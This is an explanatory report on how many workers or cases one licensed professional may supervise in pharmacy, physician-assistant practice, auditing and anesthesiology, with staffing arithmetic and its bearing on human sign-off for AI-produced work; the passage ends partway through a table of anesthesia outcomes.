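# How Much Work One Accountable Professional Can Sign For: Supervision Ratios in Medicine, Auditing and Engineering, and What They Imply for AI Output

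## How the ratio of signers to work is measured

In many professions, one licensed person answers for work that other people did. A pharmacist approves prescriptions filled by technicians, an audit partner signs an opinion based on a team's work, and an engineer seals drawings by junior staff. The accountable signer is the licensed person whose signature, seal or recorded approval makes them answerable for a piece of work. Supervised output is work that the signer answers for but did not do entirely themselves, whether people or machines did the rest. A sign-off rule is a legal or contractual requirement that an accountable signer approve output before anyone uses it.

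The Wisconsin Pharmacy Examining Board's *Chapter Phar 7 Pharmacy Practice* (2024) requires a three-part final check of every prescription: the label must be correct, the drug must be the right one, and a pharmacist must review the patient's record for allergies, interactions, unsuitable doses and similar problems. The prescription record must name the pharmacist responsible for each part. A specially trained technician may do the label and product checks and be named for them instead, but a supervising pharmacist is still responsible for the outcome. California's *Business and Professions Code section 4115.5* makes a pharmacist "directly responsible" for a trainee's conduct and allows the pharmacist to verify the trainee's work by initialing the label before the patient receives the medicine.

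These old arrangements matter more now that artificial intelligence (AI) can do much of the work in some licensed professions but has no license to sign with. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, had three language models score how far AI could perform the tasks of each occupation in the United States. The average score rose from about 12 points out of 100 for the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT to about 45 for AI agents, which carry out multi-step work on their own. These scores are the models' estimates of what AI could do and don't measure actual use. The models also marked the parts of each task on which people keep an advantage. One reason they could give was "institutional authority", meaning that law or custom requires a human to own the decision even where AI did the underlying work. The researchers gave the models examples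 that include a physician signing a diagnosis, an accountant certifying financial statements and an engineer stamping structural plans.

*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes the same division in Indian accounting, where AI can draft the numbers but only a chartered accountant can certify the statements, because the liability for a wrong certification is severe. According to the paper, explicit points of human approval may matter more when AI moves from single decisions to whole workflows.

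The amount of paid work such a rule preserves depends on how much one person can sign for. Suppose software takes over the work of a hundred bookkeepers and the law still requires an accountant's approval. The rule preserves one job if one accountant can approve all of it, and twenty if the approvals keep twenty accountants busy.

### Three units

Different professions measure the work behind a signature in different ways: people supervised per signer, items per signer per day, or the signer's share of total hours.

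A headcount is a simple measure that an inspector can check on a visit. California's pharmacy law, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, allows a pharmacy with one pharmacist no more than three technicians on the ordinary tasks of filling prescriptions. Clerical staff do not count toward the three, so adding clerks leaves the legal ratio unchanged. A headcount also leaves out how much each person produces. Three technicians with a counting machine may fill several times as many prescriptions as three without one. When software produces the supervised output, there may be no people to count, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the speed and volume at which AI agents act already exceed the span of control of the human who is legally responsible for them.

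Items per signer per day comes closer to measuring the work itself. It also sets an upper limit on attention, since someone who approves 100 items in an eight-hour day has at most 4.8 minutes for each. But it counts every item equally, and items differ in size. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, compares a patent application that has three claims and a ten-page specification with one that has fifty claims, a 120-page specification and eighty cited references. A daily count also doesn't measure how carefully the signer looked, and there is evidence that people check less carefully when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. They then searched less and granted more, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

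Auditors traditionally count hours. In November 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American public companies, adopted disclosure requirements, the first of which is "partner and manager involvement". TXCPA's *PCAOB Adopts New Audit Firm and Engagement-Level Metrics Disclosures* (2025) explains this as the hours of senior auditors compared with those of junior staff. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* noted that the requirements also needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission to take effect. The metric combines partners' hours with managers' hours, although managers do not sign the opinion, so the reported share could look respectable even if the signer's own share is small.

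The signer's share of hours also leaves out work done by software, a weakness that matters more for AI. Suppose the signer works 10 hours on an engagement and the staff work 190, so the signer's share is 5 percent. If software takes over 100 of the staff hours, the share doubles to 10 percent, even though the signer has done nothing differently.

One of the three units can also change while the other two stay the same. Imagine a signer who spends a full eight-hour day approving the work of three people, each of whom prepares 100 items a day. The signer works a quarter of the team's total hours and has 1.6 minutes for each of the 300 items. If a tool then doubles the three assistants' output, the headcount is still three and the signer's share of hours is still a quarter, so neither figure shows that the time for each item has fallen to 0.8 minutes.

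### Caps and averages

A cap is a legal limit on how much one signer may answer for. A headcount cap limits how many people one signer may supervise, and a volume cap limits how many items one person may examine in a day. A measured average describes what signers do in practice, whether or not any law limits them, and includes both quiet rural offices and busy city ones.

Neither number is enough by itself to tell whether a limit affects anybody. A cap is binding if practice reaches it, so that changing the cap would change staffing. In November 2024, the California State Board of Pharmacy described the legal limit at the time as one technician for a pharmacy with a single pharmacist, plus two for each additional pharmacist. That cap was binding for an owner with one pharmacist and one technician who wanted a second technician. It made no difference to an owner with too little business to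 employ any technicians, nor would the later increase to three.

The average ratio can be misleading about whether a legal cap limits staffing. Suppose the cap is three technicians per pharmacist and that, of five pharmacies with one pharmacist each, three employ three technicians and two employ one. The average is 2.2, below the cap, yet three of the five owners may want to hire more technicians than the law allows. The number of signers exactly at the cap is better evidence of whether it binds, and the change in staffing after a legislature moves the cap is better still. If few signers reach the cap, an estimate based on it will overstate how much work a typical signer is responsible for.

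### The staffing formula

Once the work comes in countable items, the number of signers follows from four quantities:

signers needed = items a year × review share × review time ÷ a signer's working minutes a year

*Items a year* is the number of things that come up for approval, such as prescriptions, scans or sets of accounts. The formula takes this number as given, but AI can change it quickly where anyone may submit work. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and Naito reports that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

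*Review share* is the fraction of items that a human signer examines at all. Sometimes a regulator sets it. Before a Wisconsin technician may check other technicians' work, a pharmacist must audit all of at least 500 trial checks over at least five days, and the technician must get 99.8 percent of them right, which allows one mistake in 500. After that, the pharmacist must audit only 5 percent of the technician's checks. Sometimes software sets the share instead. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a classifier that returns a set of possible answers for each case and passes the case to a human expert unless the set contains exactly one answer.

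*Review time* is the number of minutes a signer spends on one item before approving it. In Naito's analysis, a reviewer works out what kind of statement they are reading (a fact, an inference, a calculation), judges whether it holds up, and then acts on the judgment, for instance by drafting a reasoned rejection. Better software tends to shorten the second step, but Naito expects much of the time saved to come from skipped checks, since people check less when errors are rare. Review time therefore can't distinguish an efficient signer from an inattentive one, since either may approve items quickly.

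*Working minutes a year* is the time one signer has available for review. The examples below assume 96,000 minutes (200 eight-hour days, or 1,600 hours), which is not a measured average.

If signers examine every one of a million items a year and spend 4.8 minutes on each, the reviews take 4.8 million minutes. At 1,600 hours, or 96,000 minutes, per signer per year, that requires 50 signers. If they examine only one item in ten, the reviews take 480,000 minutes and require five signers. The number of signers is proportional to the number of items, the share examined and the time per review, so cutting the review time to 2.4 minutes saves as many signers as examining half the items. Raising the hours per signer to 1,800 a year reduces the 50 signers only to about 44.

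Health planners have used the same arithmetic for decades. WHO's *Workload Indicators of Staffing Need (WISN) User Manual* describes a method that sets a time standard for each part of a health worker's job. The principle, which the manual traces to business, reached the health sector only in the late 1990s. The method divides the available working time by the minutes one activity takes. In the example above, that gives 20,000 items a year for each signer, so a million items again need 50 signers.

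When one item needs several kinds of review, the formula works only if one applies it to each kind separately and adds the results. The Wisconsin pharmacist may leave most product checks to a technician but must still review the patient's record for every prescription. Suppose, for illustration, that the 4.8 minutes consist of 3 minutes on the patient's record and 1.8 minutes on the label and the drug. Reducing the review share to 5 percent for the label and the drug alone brings the total to 3.09 million minutes, or about 32 signers. Applying the 5 percent to the whole job would wrongly give two or three.

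The formula also works in reverse. If an organization has 50 signers and cannot find more, and the number of items triples, the signers must examine only a third of the items, spend only 1.6 minutes on each, or do some mixture of the two. Naito writes this as a constraint that the number of outputs multiplied by the reviewer time each requires must not exceed the reviewer time available. The classifier described above is designed to tolerate a higher error rate when experts are scarce, so that fewer cases reach them. A sign-off rule that sets no minimum for the share of items reviewed or the time spent on each lets an employer keep the number of signers fixed and cut review to fit.

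Hiring reviewers helps less than it seems to if volume keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the load grows 30 percent a year, doubling review capacity delays overload by 2.6 years. Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits the argument to fields open to any submitter, such as patent examination, litigation and peer review. A hospital may well keep up if its own caseload sets the number of items to review.

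The formula leaves out two things, the first of which is timing. It adds up minutes over a year as if items arrived one at a time, but two may need the same signer at once. This happens routinely in concurrent supervision, where one person answers for several pieces of work that are under way together. In *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of an office where AI drafts and people review, waiting times rise steeply as the reviewers approach full capacity.

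The other is the time signers spend on duties besides review. A Wisconsin pharmacist must counsel patients who receive a drug for the first time or whose therapy changes, and the supervising pharmacist must assess the accuracy of each checking technician every quarter. This work comes out of the same 1,600 hours as review. Planners who use the WISN method account for it with allowance factors, which add the staff needed to cover support duties. If other duties take a quarter of each signer's year, 72,000 minutes remain for review, and the million items need 67 signers instead of 50.

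## Physicians and pharmacists: legal limits on how many people one professional supervises

American states license physician assistants (PAs) and nurse practitioners (NPs) to examine patients, make diagnoses and prescribe drugs. Nearly all states require PAs to have some supervision by, or collaboration with, a physician, while some let NPs practice independently, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Legal requirements for supervising non-physician clinicians*.

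The physician in such an arrangement is an accountable signer, but in a looser way than a pharmacist, who approves prescriptions one at a time. The physician signs a written practice agreement with the PA that covers every later visit. In California, according to a March 2025 staff background paper for a state Senate committee, the supervising physician oversees the PA's activities and accepts responsibility for the medical services the PA provides. The physician need not be in the building, but must be reachable by telephone or other electronic means while the PA examines a patient.

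States differ on when the physician is liable for an NP's or PA's mistakes. *NP & PA Collaboration Law* (2026), a guide by Zivian Health, which builds compliance software for clinics, reports that in some states the agreement alone makes the physician liable, while in others the physician must also have been at fault.

### What the states count

*How Many NPs Can a Physician Supervise?* (Turitzin, 2026) reviews the statutes and board rules of the 50 states and the District of Columbia and finds no numeric limit in 39 of them. Turitzin founded Single Aim Health, a company that finds physicians for NPs who need one. Of the 12 jurisdictions with a limit, seven count people and four count full-time equivalents, so two half-time clinicians count as one. Florida counts the offices a physician supervises. Several of the 12 set one combined limit for PAs and NPs.

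| State | What the limit counts | Limit per physician | Exceptions and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | People | 4 NPs; 8 PAs under a separate statute | The PA limit was 4 until 2026 |
| Nevada | People | 3 NPs and PAs together | The medical board may approve more |
| New York | People working off site | 4 NPs | NPs on the same premises do not count |
| Texas | Full-time equivalents | 7, NPs and PAs together | No limit in qualifying hospital practices or medically underserved areas |
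| Alabama | Hours a week | 360 hours, or 9 full-time equivalents | Includes PAs, nurse-midwives and agreements in other states |
| South Carolina | Full-time equivalents and people at once | 6 of each | Both limits apply |
| Florida | Offices | 4 primary-care or 2 specialist offices | No limit on the people in each office |
| Indiana | Nothing | None | Weekly random review of at least 5 percent of charts and medications |
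| West Virginia | Nothing binding | None | The medical board recommends at most 3 full-time equivalents, or 4 in hospitals and free clinics |

The number of physicians a practice with twelve half-time NPs needs depends on what its state counts. Nevada counts twelve people, so the practice needs four physicians unless the board grants an exception. Texas counts six full-time equivalents, so one physician is enough. One is also enough in South Carolina if no more than six of the NPs see patients at the same time, a condition similar in kind to Medicare's limit of four simultaneous cases for anesthesiologists. In Florida, twelve or even fifty NPs could work in one office under one physician.

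Most jurisdictions do limit the number of PAs per physician, though the published totals are older than those for NPs. An American Medical Association (AMA) chart, which dates from 2024 at the latest, counts 39 states with a limit. (Turitzin's 39, by coincidence, are the jurisdictions without an NP limit.) *The Six Key Elements of a Modern PA Practice Act* (2017, updated to February 2020), from the PAs' national academy, AAPA, lists 14 jurisdictions, out of 51, where a physician may work with any number of PAs, which leaves 37 with a limit. The totals differ by two, so the organizations must have classified a couple of states differently or counted in different years.

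The number of states with a ratio has probably fallen since then. The California committee paper noted in 2025 that some states had eliminated their ratios. AAPA's *PA State Practice Environment* (2026), a map current to August 2026, treats the absence of a ratio as a feature of a modern PA law. In Virginia, a law of April 2026 removed the practice agreement for experienced PAs, according to *PA Practice Modernization in 2026* (2026), a roundup by the insurance broker CM&F Group. Without an agreement, a ratio has little to apply to. California still counts toward the total because it raised its limit rather than removing it. This evidence supports little more than "somewhat fewer than 39", and an exact figure for 2026 would require checking every state's current law.

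### How much the physician must look at

According to the AMA chart, 20 states also require a physician to co-sign a certain percentage or number of a PA's charts. AAPA's 2020 list has 34 jurisdictions that left co-signature to the practice, which implies that 17 did not.

Zivian's March 2026 comparison, the newest national one, is broader because it also counts regular meetings and chart reviews that need no signature. In a count of its PA entries, 18 jurisdictions require a specific amount of chart review or frequent meetings, and another 20 require some oversight but leave the amount open or ask for it only rarely. Ten require a physician but no chart review or meetings, and three (Iowa, North Dakota and Wyoming) are listed as independent. Co-signature appears by name only in the PA entry for Pennsylvania, which relaxes its rules after a PA's first year.

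Supervision requirements commonly ease with experience in this way. Kansas requires weekly chart review during the first month of a PA's work with a physician and only periodic review afterwards. In many states, NPs can leave the arrangement altogether after a set number of hours, such as 2,080 in Minnesota and 6,240 in Arkansas. Wisconsin's rule for pharmacy technicians requires checks of every item during a trial and of a small sample afterwards. But Zivian reports that New York passed a law requiring experienced NPs, who had been able to practice independently, to maintain a relationship with a physician again from July 2026.

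### California's change from four to eight

Since 2008, California had limited each physician to supervising four PAs. The state made two exceptions before the legislature raised the limit. It waived the limit during the COVID-19 emergency, for three years according to a note by the law firm Hooper Lundy. Then a 2023 law allowed eight PAs per physician if the PAs did nothing but evaluate patients at home, without treating them directly or prescribing.

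The general increase came in AB 1501, a "sunset" bill, which is the periodic law that keeps a licensing board in existence. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) lists the limit of eight among the Senate's changes, so the Assembly's 75–1 vote on June 2, 2025 came before the new ratio was in the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 1, and since January 1, 2026 a physician in any setting may supervise up to eight PAs at a time.

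Supporters based their case on access to care. The committee paper cited a projected shortage of 4,103 full-time primary care clinicians in California by 2030. It also quoted a 2018 report from the Healthforce Center at the University of California, San Francisco and the California Health Care Foundation, which argued that a cap keeps clinics from expanding to meet demand and that PAs are more likely than physicians to work in rural and low-income areas. The quoted argument is plausible, but the passage includes no measurement of any cap's effect.

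Vasco Deon Kidd, the president of the state's PA board, made the same case to legislators when an Assembly member asked him about expanding PA practice in the Central Valley. According to the Physician Assistant Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2025), he said that revising the ratio would do more than most other measures to enlarge the workforce in underserved areas. He also reported that only one of the state's 20 accredited PA programs is in the Central Valley. The local supply of PAs may limit care there as much as the ratio does.

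The legislature's last analysis of the bill had no opposition on file, and the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 1501* (2025) lists "None received". All the organized effort was in support. In *Important Announcement*, CAPA, the state's PA academy, credited months of work by its leaders and lobbyists. At the PA board's August meeting, its vice president, Juan Armenta, said he was grateful that the legislature had made the decision instead of the board, and Kidd agreed.

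None of these documents explains why the limit should be eight and not six or twelve. The number seems to come from the 2023 law on home evaluations, since Kidd argued that extending its ratio to all settings would create consistency and reflect current practice. But that law covered PAs who did not prescribe, and Kidd said about 95 percent of PAs nationwide do. The legislature therefore applied a ratio designed for light work to all work. The Senate analysis mentions the waiver that removed the limit for three years but doesn't report its results, although that period was an obvious place to look for harm or benefit.

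The change was not based on a tool either. The committee paper discussed AI as a separate issue and did not connect it to supervision.

The old cap can't by itself have limited how many PAs worked in California. The state has just over 18,000 licensed PAs, so about 4,500 physicians could have supervised all of them at four PAs each, or about 2,250 at eight, and California has many times that number of physicians. The cap could have limited a particular employer, such as a rural clinic with one physician. Turitzin describes companies operating in several states whose physicians quickly reach the maximum in California, Texas and Georgia, though his firm makes its money by supplying such companies with more physicians.

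### What eight PAs amount to in visits

A limit of eight PAs per physician does not limit how much care those PAs provide. Suppose a PA sees 20 patients a day and a physician takes five minutes to review a chart. These figures are illustrative, not measured averages. The table shows the physician's day for three different shares of charts reviewed.

| PAs supervised | Visits a day | Review of 5 percent | Review of 20 percent | Review of every chart |
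|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80 | 4 charts, 20 minutes | 16 charts, 80 minutes | 80 charts, 400 minutes |
| 8 | 160 | 8 charts, 40 minutes | 32 charts, 160 minutes | 160 charts, 800 minutes |

In an eight-hour day of 480 minutes, a physician who had to read every chart could supervise four PAs but would have time for almost nothing else, and could not supervise eight. If the physician read only 5 percent of charts, the minimum that Indiana requires for NPs, reviewing the work of eight PAs would take 40 minutes and leave the rest of the day for patients. A physician who did nothing but review charts could cover at most about 5 PAs when reading every chart, or 96 when reading one in twenty.

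The share of work a physician must review therefore matters far more than whether the limit is four PAs or eight. California leaves that share to the practice. Zivian lists the state as requiring a quality-assurance process for PAs, with no percentage. At 20 visits each per day over 200 working days, eight PAs would handle 32,000 visits a year. One physician has accepted responsibility for all of them, but the law does not set how many the physician must review.

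The supervising physician's workload also depends on how many visits each PA handles. Eight PAs produce 80 visits a day at 10 each and 240 at 30 each, under the same legal ratio. Software could raise the visit rate without changing the headcount. Bhavana Prakash, a member of California's PA board, told its August meeting that some institutions already use a chatbot to capture the conversation between PA and patient, and warned of errors and omissions when nobody reviews the notes carefully. If such a tool let each PA handle five more visits a day, the physician would answer for 40 more, many with machine-drafted notes. A volume cap, such as the federal limit on slides per day in cytology, would at least count the added visits.

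A headcount makes more sense as a limit on interruptions. The California physician supervises concurrently, since they have to be reachable while PAs examine patients, and all eight PAs can need advice at once. If each PA had 20 visits a day and one visit in ten led to a five-minute call, the physician would spend 80 minutes a day on 16 calls, at moments they don't choose. The number of PAs working at the same time is therefore a reasonable thing to count, and California and South Carolina count it. Texas and Alabama add up working time over the week, which measures it less directly.

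### The case for a number and the case against

Turitzin found that most statutes set a limit without giving a reason for it. South Carolina comes closest to giving one, in guidance from its nursing and medical boards that explains the limits and ties the physician's role to quality of care and patient safety. The implied argument is that a physician who is responsible for too many people will respond slowly and review too little. Hooper Lundy warned its clients in California that a ratio of eight may increase the risk to patients for this reason. The firm also noted that insurers may set stricter limits than the state does, so a clinic's actual limit may be lower than the legal maximum.

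Some states regulate supervision without setting a maximum number. In Illinois, a physician may sign agreements with any number of advanced practice nurses, a group that includes NPs, but risks discipline if having too many impairs the collaboration. North Carolina judges supervision case by case, with the number of people supervised as one factor. These standards reflect workload better than a headcount, since a physician with ten experienced NPs may have less to do than one with three beginners. They are also harder to enforce. An inspector in California can establish in a few minutes that a physician is supervising a ninth PA, but showing that supervision in Illinois was inadequate requires examining how the physician worked.

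Opponents of caps argue that they restrict access and also raise costs. NPs, or their employers, often pay the supervising physician a monthly fee, and a cap limits how many places each physician can offer. Turitzin compared five states with limits (California, Texas, Oklahoma, Ohio and Florida) with five states without (Pennsylvania, Michigan, Massachusetts, Indiana and New Jersey). Fees averaged about $636 a month in the first group, 37 percent more than the $464 average in the second. This is the nearest thing to a measured effect of the limits, but it is weak evidence. His company selected the ten states, and he acknowledges that rules on distance, chart review and meetings also affect the price. The comparison also does not show whether patients in the capped states got better care for the higher fees.

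PA organizations go further and want to end the required tie to a physician. AAPA's *PA Practice Modernization* argues that this would free physicians from liability for care they took no part in. The argument is somewhat persuasive when the physician sees only one chart in twenty, but it is unclear who, apart from the PA, would notice a pattern of errors in the other nineteen.

Texas lifts its supervision cap in qualifying hospital practices and in practices that serve medically underserved populations, and Missouri lifts its cap for hospital employees who provide inpatient care. The hospital exceptions are consistent with a concern for safety, because other physicians are usually close by. The exception for underserved populations is harder to justify on safety grounds, since physicians tend to be scarce there. It makes more sense as a judgment that a thinly supervised clinician is better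 than no clinician.

### Pharmacists and technicians

California made a similar change for pharmacies on the same day. Becker's Hospital Review's *California moves to ease pharmacy staffing limits* described the state's limits on technicians as among the strictest in the country. AB 1503, the sunset bill for the state's pharmacy board, raised those limits after passing a Senate committee 10–0 in July 2025. The governor approved it on October 1 (California Legislature, *AB 1503*, 2025). The new provisions took effect on January 1, 2026 unless the act specified otherwise, according to the law firm Quarles' summary, *California Enacts Sweeping Pharmacy Bill Extending Board Sunset and Requiring Nonresident PIC*.

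California's old rule allowed one technician for a pharmacy's first pharmacist and two for each additional pharmacist. University of San Diego's *California Board of Pharmacy Sunset Bill Sent to Governor for Signature* gives the new rule as three technicians per pharmacist. On that reading, a pharmacy with one pharmacist goes from one technician to three, while a pharmacy with four goes from seven to twelve, an increase of about 70 percent. The usual description, "from one technician to three", therefore fits only the smallest pharmacies. According to the same summary, the pharmacist-in-charge, the licensee responsible for running the pharmacy, decides the ratio actually used there. The law therefore sets a maximum, and a professional chooses the ratio within it, much as with physicians.

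Adding technicians does not give the pharmacist more time. If three technicians each prepare 100 prescriptions a day, the pharmacist has 1.6 minutes for each one, the same as the signer with three assistants in the earlier example. A higher ratio raises output safely only where too few technicians were limiting it, for instance where the pharmacist had been counting tablets as well as checking them.

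Colorado changed who does the checking. Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1336* (2026), which the governor approved on May 29, 2026, allows pharmacy technicians to perform "final product verification" under a pharmacist's supervision. The act defines this as a physical check that the product taken from the shelf is the right drug, strength and formulation for the prescription. It happens after a pharmacist has reviewed the prescription for accuracy and for whether the treatment suits the patient. Three kinds of verification may now pass from the pharmacist to others:

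- a second technician or an intern checks the prescription that a first one prepared;
- a second technician or an intern checks drugs that a first one repackaged from bulk into single doses;
- staff use a barcode or other technology to verify each drug before a health-care provider administers it to a patient.

The program excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, and any task that requires clinical judgment. The National Association of Chain Drug Stores' news page *Colorado* (2026) reports that the state's pharmacy board adopted the detailed rules on October 1, 2026, and that technicians must be certified and trained to take part.

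The act adds these provisions to the section of Colorado law that contains the supervision ratio but leaves the ratio unchanged, so a count of technicians per pharmacist would not show the reform's effect. The pharmacist's review share for one part of the job can fall from every product to whatever sample the quality program requires. In the earlier illustration of a 4.8-minute review, a pharmacist who hands over the 1.8 minutes spent on the label and the drug has only the 3 minutes on the patient's record left, and can cover 160 prescriptions a day instead of 100. Colorado's reform therefore raises the number of prescriptions one pharmacist can cover without spending less time on each patient's record. California's does not, because it gives the pharmacist more people to answer for without reducing what the pharmacist must do personally for each item.

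It also makes the quality of the technicians' checks the central question. In a letter supporting the bill, NACDS (2026) cited pilot studies in Iowa, Wisconsin and Tennessee in which technicians verified other technicians' work safely and accurately. It said the results built on decades of experience in hospitals. The association paid for the research, and its members stand to save pharmacists' time if legislatures accept the findings, so independent replication would be stronger evidence. Wisconsin's permanent rule sets the number of trial checks, the accuracy required and the share audited afterwards. Colorado's act sets none of these figures, but it requires a continuous quality assessment system that records errors, including those that never reach a patient. It leaves training, excluded drugs and liability to the board's rules.

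The act also requires any Colorado pharmacy that starts a verification program to write a plan for maintaining pharmacists' hours and redirecting them to direct patient care. A chain that fills 1,600 prescriptions a day needs 16 pharmacists for review if each prescription takes 4.8 minutes, but 10 if each takes 3 minutes. The act sets no minimum number of hours, so what happens to the other six pharmacists depends on the plans that pharmacies write and on how closely the board reads them.

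## Anesthesiologists: several operations at once

An anesthesiologist is a physician who keeps surgical patients unconscious, free of pain and stable. In many American operating rooms, a nurse anesthetist (a nurse with specialist training in anesthesia) or another clinician stays with the patient throughout, while one anesthesiologist oversees several rooms at once. University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* describes this as the most common arrangement in the country. This supervision is demanding because patients in different rooms can need the anesthesiologist at the same time.

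### Medicare's limit of four

Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people aged 65 and over, pays anesthesiologists for the "medical direction" of up to four cases at a time. The conditions have applied since 1999. According to eCFR's *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings*, the online text of the regulation, the physician must do seven things for each patient:

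- examine and evaluate the patient before the anesthetic;
- prescribe the anesthesia plan;
- take part personally in the most demanding steps, including induction (putting the patient under) and emergence (waking the patient) where these apply;
- make sure that a qualified person carries out any step the physician does not;
- monitor the anesthetic at frequent intervals;
- remain physically present and available for emergencies;
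- provide any care the patient needs afterwards.

In the meantime, the physician may not provide other services that would break one of these conditions, and must personally document in each patient's record that they met them. Unlike California's limit on physician assistants, Medicare's rule also specifies what the signer must do in every case.

The limit is a condition of payment and does not prohibit a fifth case. *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from the Medicare claims processor Noridian, classes work on more than four concurrent cases, without all seven steps, as "medical supervision", which Medicare pays at a lower rate.

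Medicare's payment rules encourage anesthesiologists to direct up to four rooms at once, but no more. Under a manual from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a physician directing two, three or four cases receives 50 percent of the solo fee for each. If the cases have the same solo fee, two rooms bring in one full fee, three bring in one and a half, and four bring in two. A fifth case moves all five to a lower rate, so it raises the physician's income only if that rate is more than 40 percent of the solo fee. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns, Saager, Cassidy and colleagues, 2022) describes ratios above four as relatively uncommon in the United States.

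Medicare's rule also affects patients with other insurance. Many hospitals withhold patients' insurance details from staff to reduce the risk of substandard care, and so supervise everyone by Medicare's standard (Epstein and Dexter 2012, *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*). Accreditation rules set a stricter limit for trainees, allowing an anesthesiologist to supervise residents in no more than two rooms at once. Medicare's payments for teaching also stop at two rooms.

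### When two rooms need the same person

Suppose an anesthesiologist directs three rooms, and each needs them 10 percent of the time, independently of the other two. The total demand is only 30 percent of the anesthesiologist's day, but the rooms' needs sometimes overlap. At any given moment, the chance that no room needs the anesthesiologist is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, and the chance that exactly one does is 24.3 percent. In the remaining 2.8 percent of the time, about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day, at least two rooms need the anesthesiologist at once.

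Those 13 minutes matter more to a patient than the percentage suggests. When one room needs the anesthesiologist, there is a 19 percent chance (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) that at least one of the other two needs them at the same time.

| Rooms per signer | Share of the signer's time needed | Time when two or more rooms need the signer | Chance of a competing demand when one room needs the signer |
|---|---|---|---|
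| 2 | 20% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 3 | 30% | 2.8% | 19% |
| 4 | 40% | 5.2% | 27% |
| 10 | 100% | 26.4% | 61% |

The total demand on an anesthesiologist's time grows in proportion to the number of rooms. Overlaps grow faster, roughly with the number of pairs of rooms that could need the anesthesiologist at once. Two rooms make one pair, three rooms make three pairs and four rooms make six. Based on total minutes alone, one anesthesiologist could cover ten rooms, but a hospital that wanted the anesthesiologist to be free at least four times out of five could assign only three rooms to each.

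Anesthesiologists can greatly reduce the problem by covering for each other. If eight anesthesiologists share 24 rooms, the ratio is still one to three, but they run short only when nine or more rooms need someone at once. With the same 10 percent demand, that happens about 0.03 percent of the time, or roughly nine seconds in an eight-hour day. The calculation depends on the rooms' needs being unrelated, which is far from true in a real hospital.

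### A year of operations in one hospital

Epstein and Dexter tested this with anesthesia records from May 2010 to May 2011, covering 15,656 cases in 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital. An earlier French simulation by Paoletti and Marty had predicted frequent clashes, mostly at the start of the day. Epstein and Dexter marked the minutes of each case when an anesthesiologist had to be there. These included induction until three minutes after the breathing tube was in, the minutes around its removal, turning the patient over, and placing certain lines and nerve blocks, as well as emergencies such as blood oxygen below 90 percent for two minutes. They deliberately kept the definitions narrow, so they would tend to undercount clashes.

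For each day, the researchers compared the number of rooms in use with the largest number that needed an anesthesiologist at the same time for at least five minutes. They counted a supervision lapse if a given ratio would have left too few anesthesiologists, even with all of them covering for each other. At least one lapse would have occurred on 35 percent of days with one anesthesiologist for every two rooms, and on 99 percent of days with one for every three. These figures describe hypothetical staffing, and the researchers did not observe patients left without an anesthesiologist.

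The clashes came mainly from the timetable. Many hospitals start their first operations together and closely track on-time starts, so many patients need induction at once. On at least 96 percent of days, the demand for anesthesiologists peaked by 8 a.m. When Epstein and Dexter left out the critical minutes up to that time, along with staff breaks, lapses at one to three fell from 99 percent of days to 14 percent, and lapses at one to two disappeared.

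The first cases each needed the anesthesiologist for an average of 22 minutes. If two patients are ready together and nobody else is free, the second waits about 22 minutes, and a third would wait about 44. A hospital can avoid this by staggering start times or bringing in more anesthesiologists for the first hour. Either change makes a ratio of one to three more workable for the rest of the day, but staff still need meal and rest breaks. With those breaks counted, the share of days with lapses after 8 a.m. rose to 62 percent at one to three, compared with 2 percent at one to two. The hospital would have to hire more nurse anesthetists or similar staff to cover breaks, which would use up some of the money saved on anesthesiologists.

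The definition of a lapse is open to dispute. Some of the researchers' colleagues thought that an anesthesiologist need not be in the room when an experienced nurse anesthetist starts a simple case, as long as help is immediately available, which would lower the count. But the researchers also assumed that any anesthesiologist could step in for any other, which would miss lapses when a patient needs a nerve block that the free anesthesiologist does not feel qualified to perform. In a reply, Abouleish and Stead pointed out that a case sometimes waits until the anesthesiologist is available, so a lapse in the Philadelphia figures may mean only that a case started late, with no danger to anyone.

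### Whether patients do worse

Burns and colleagues looked for harm directly, in electronic records from 23 American hospitals between January 2010 and October 2017. For each operation, they calculated how many operations the anesthesiologist was covering on average, weighted by time. If the anesthesiologist covered two operations for 12 minutes, three for 60 minutes and four for 48 minutes, the average was 3.3. The outcome was death within 30 days or any of six kinds of major complication: cardiac, respiratory, gastrointestinal, urinary, bleeding or infectious.

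Hospitals do not assign patients to busy anesthesiologists at random, so the researchers used propensity score matching. A statistical model estimated how likely each operation was to fall in a given staffing group, based on the patient's age, sex, weight and health, the type and length of the operation, the hospital and other factors. The researchers then matched operations that had nearly the same estimated likelihood but different staffing, with the one-to-two group as the reference. Matching left 578,815 of the 866,453 eligible adult patients. Another model adjusted for the remaining differences between the groups.

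| Average number of operations covered | Patients | Death or major complication, unadjusted | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48,555 | 4.88% | 5.48% |
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% | 5.06% (reference) |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.23% | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.74% | 5.75% |

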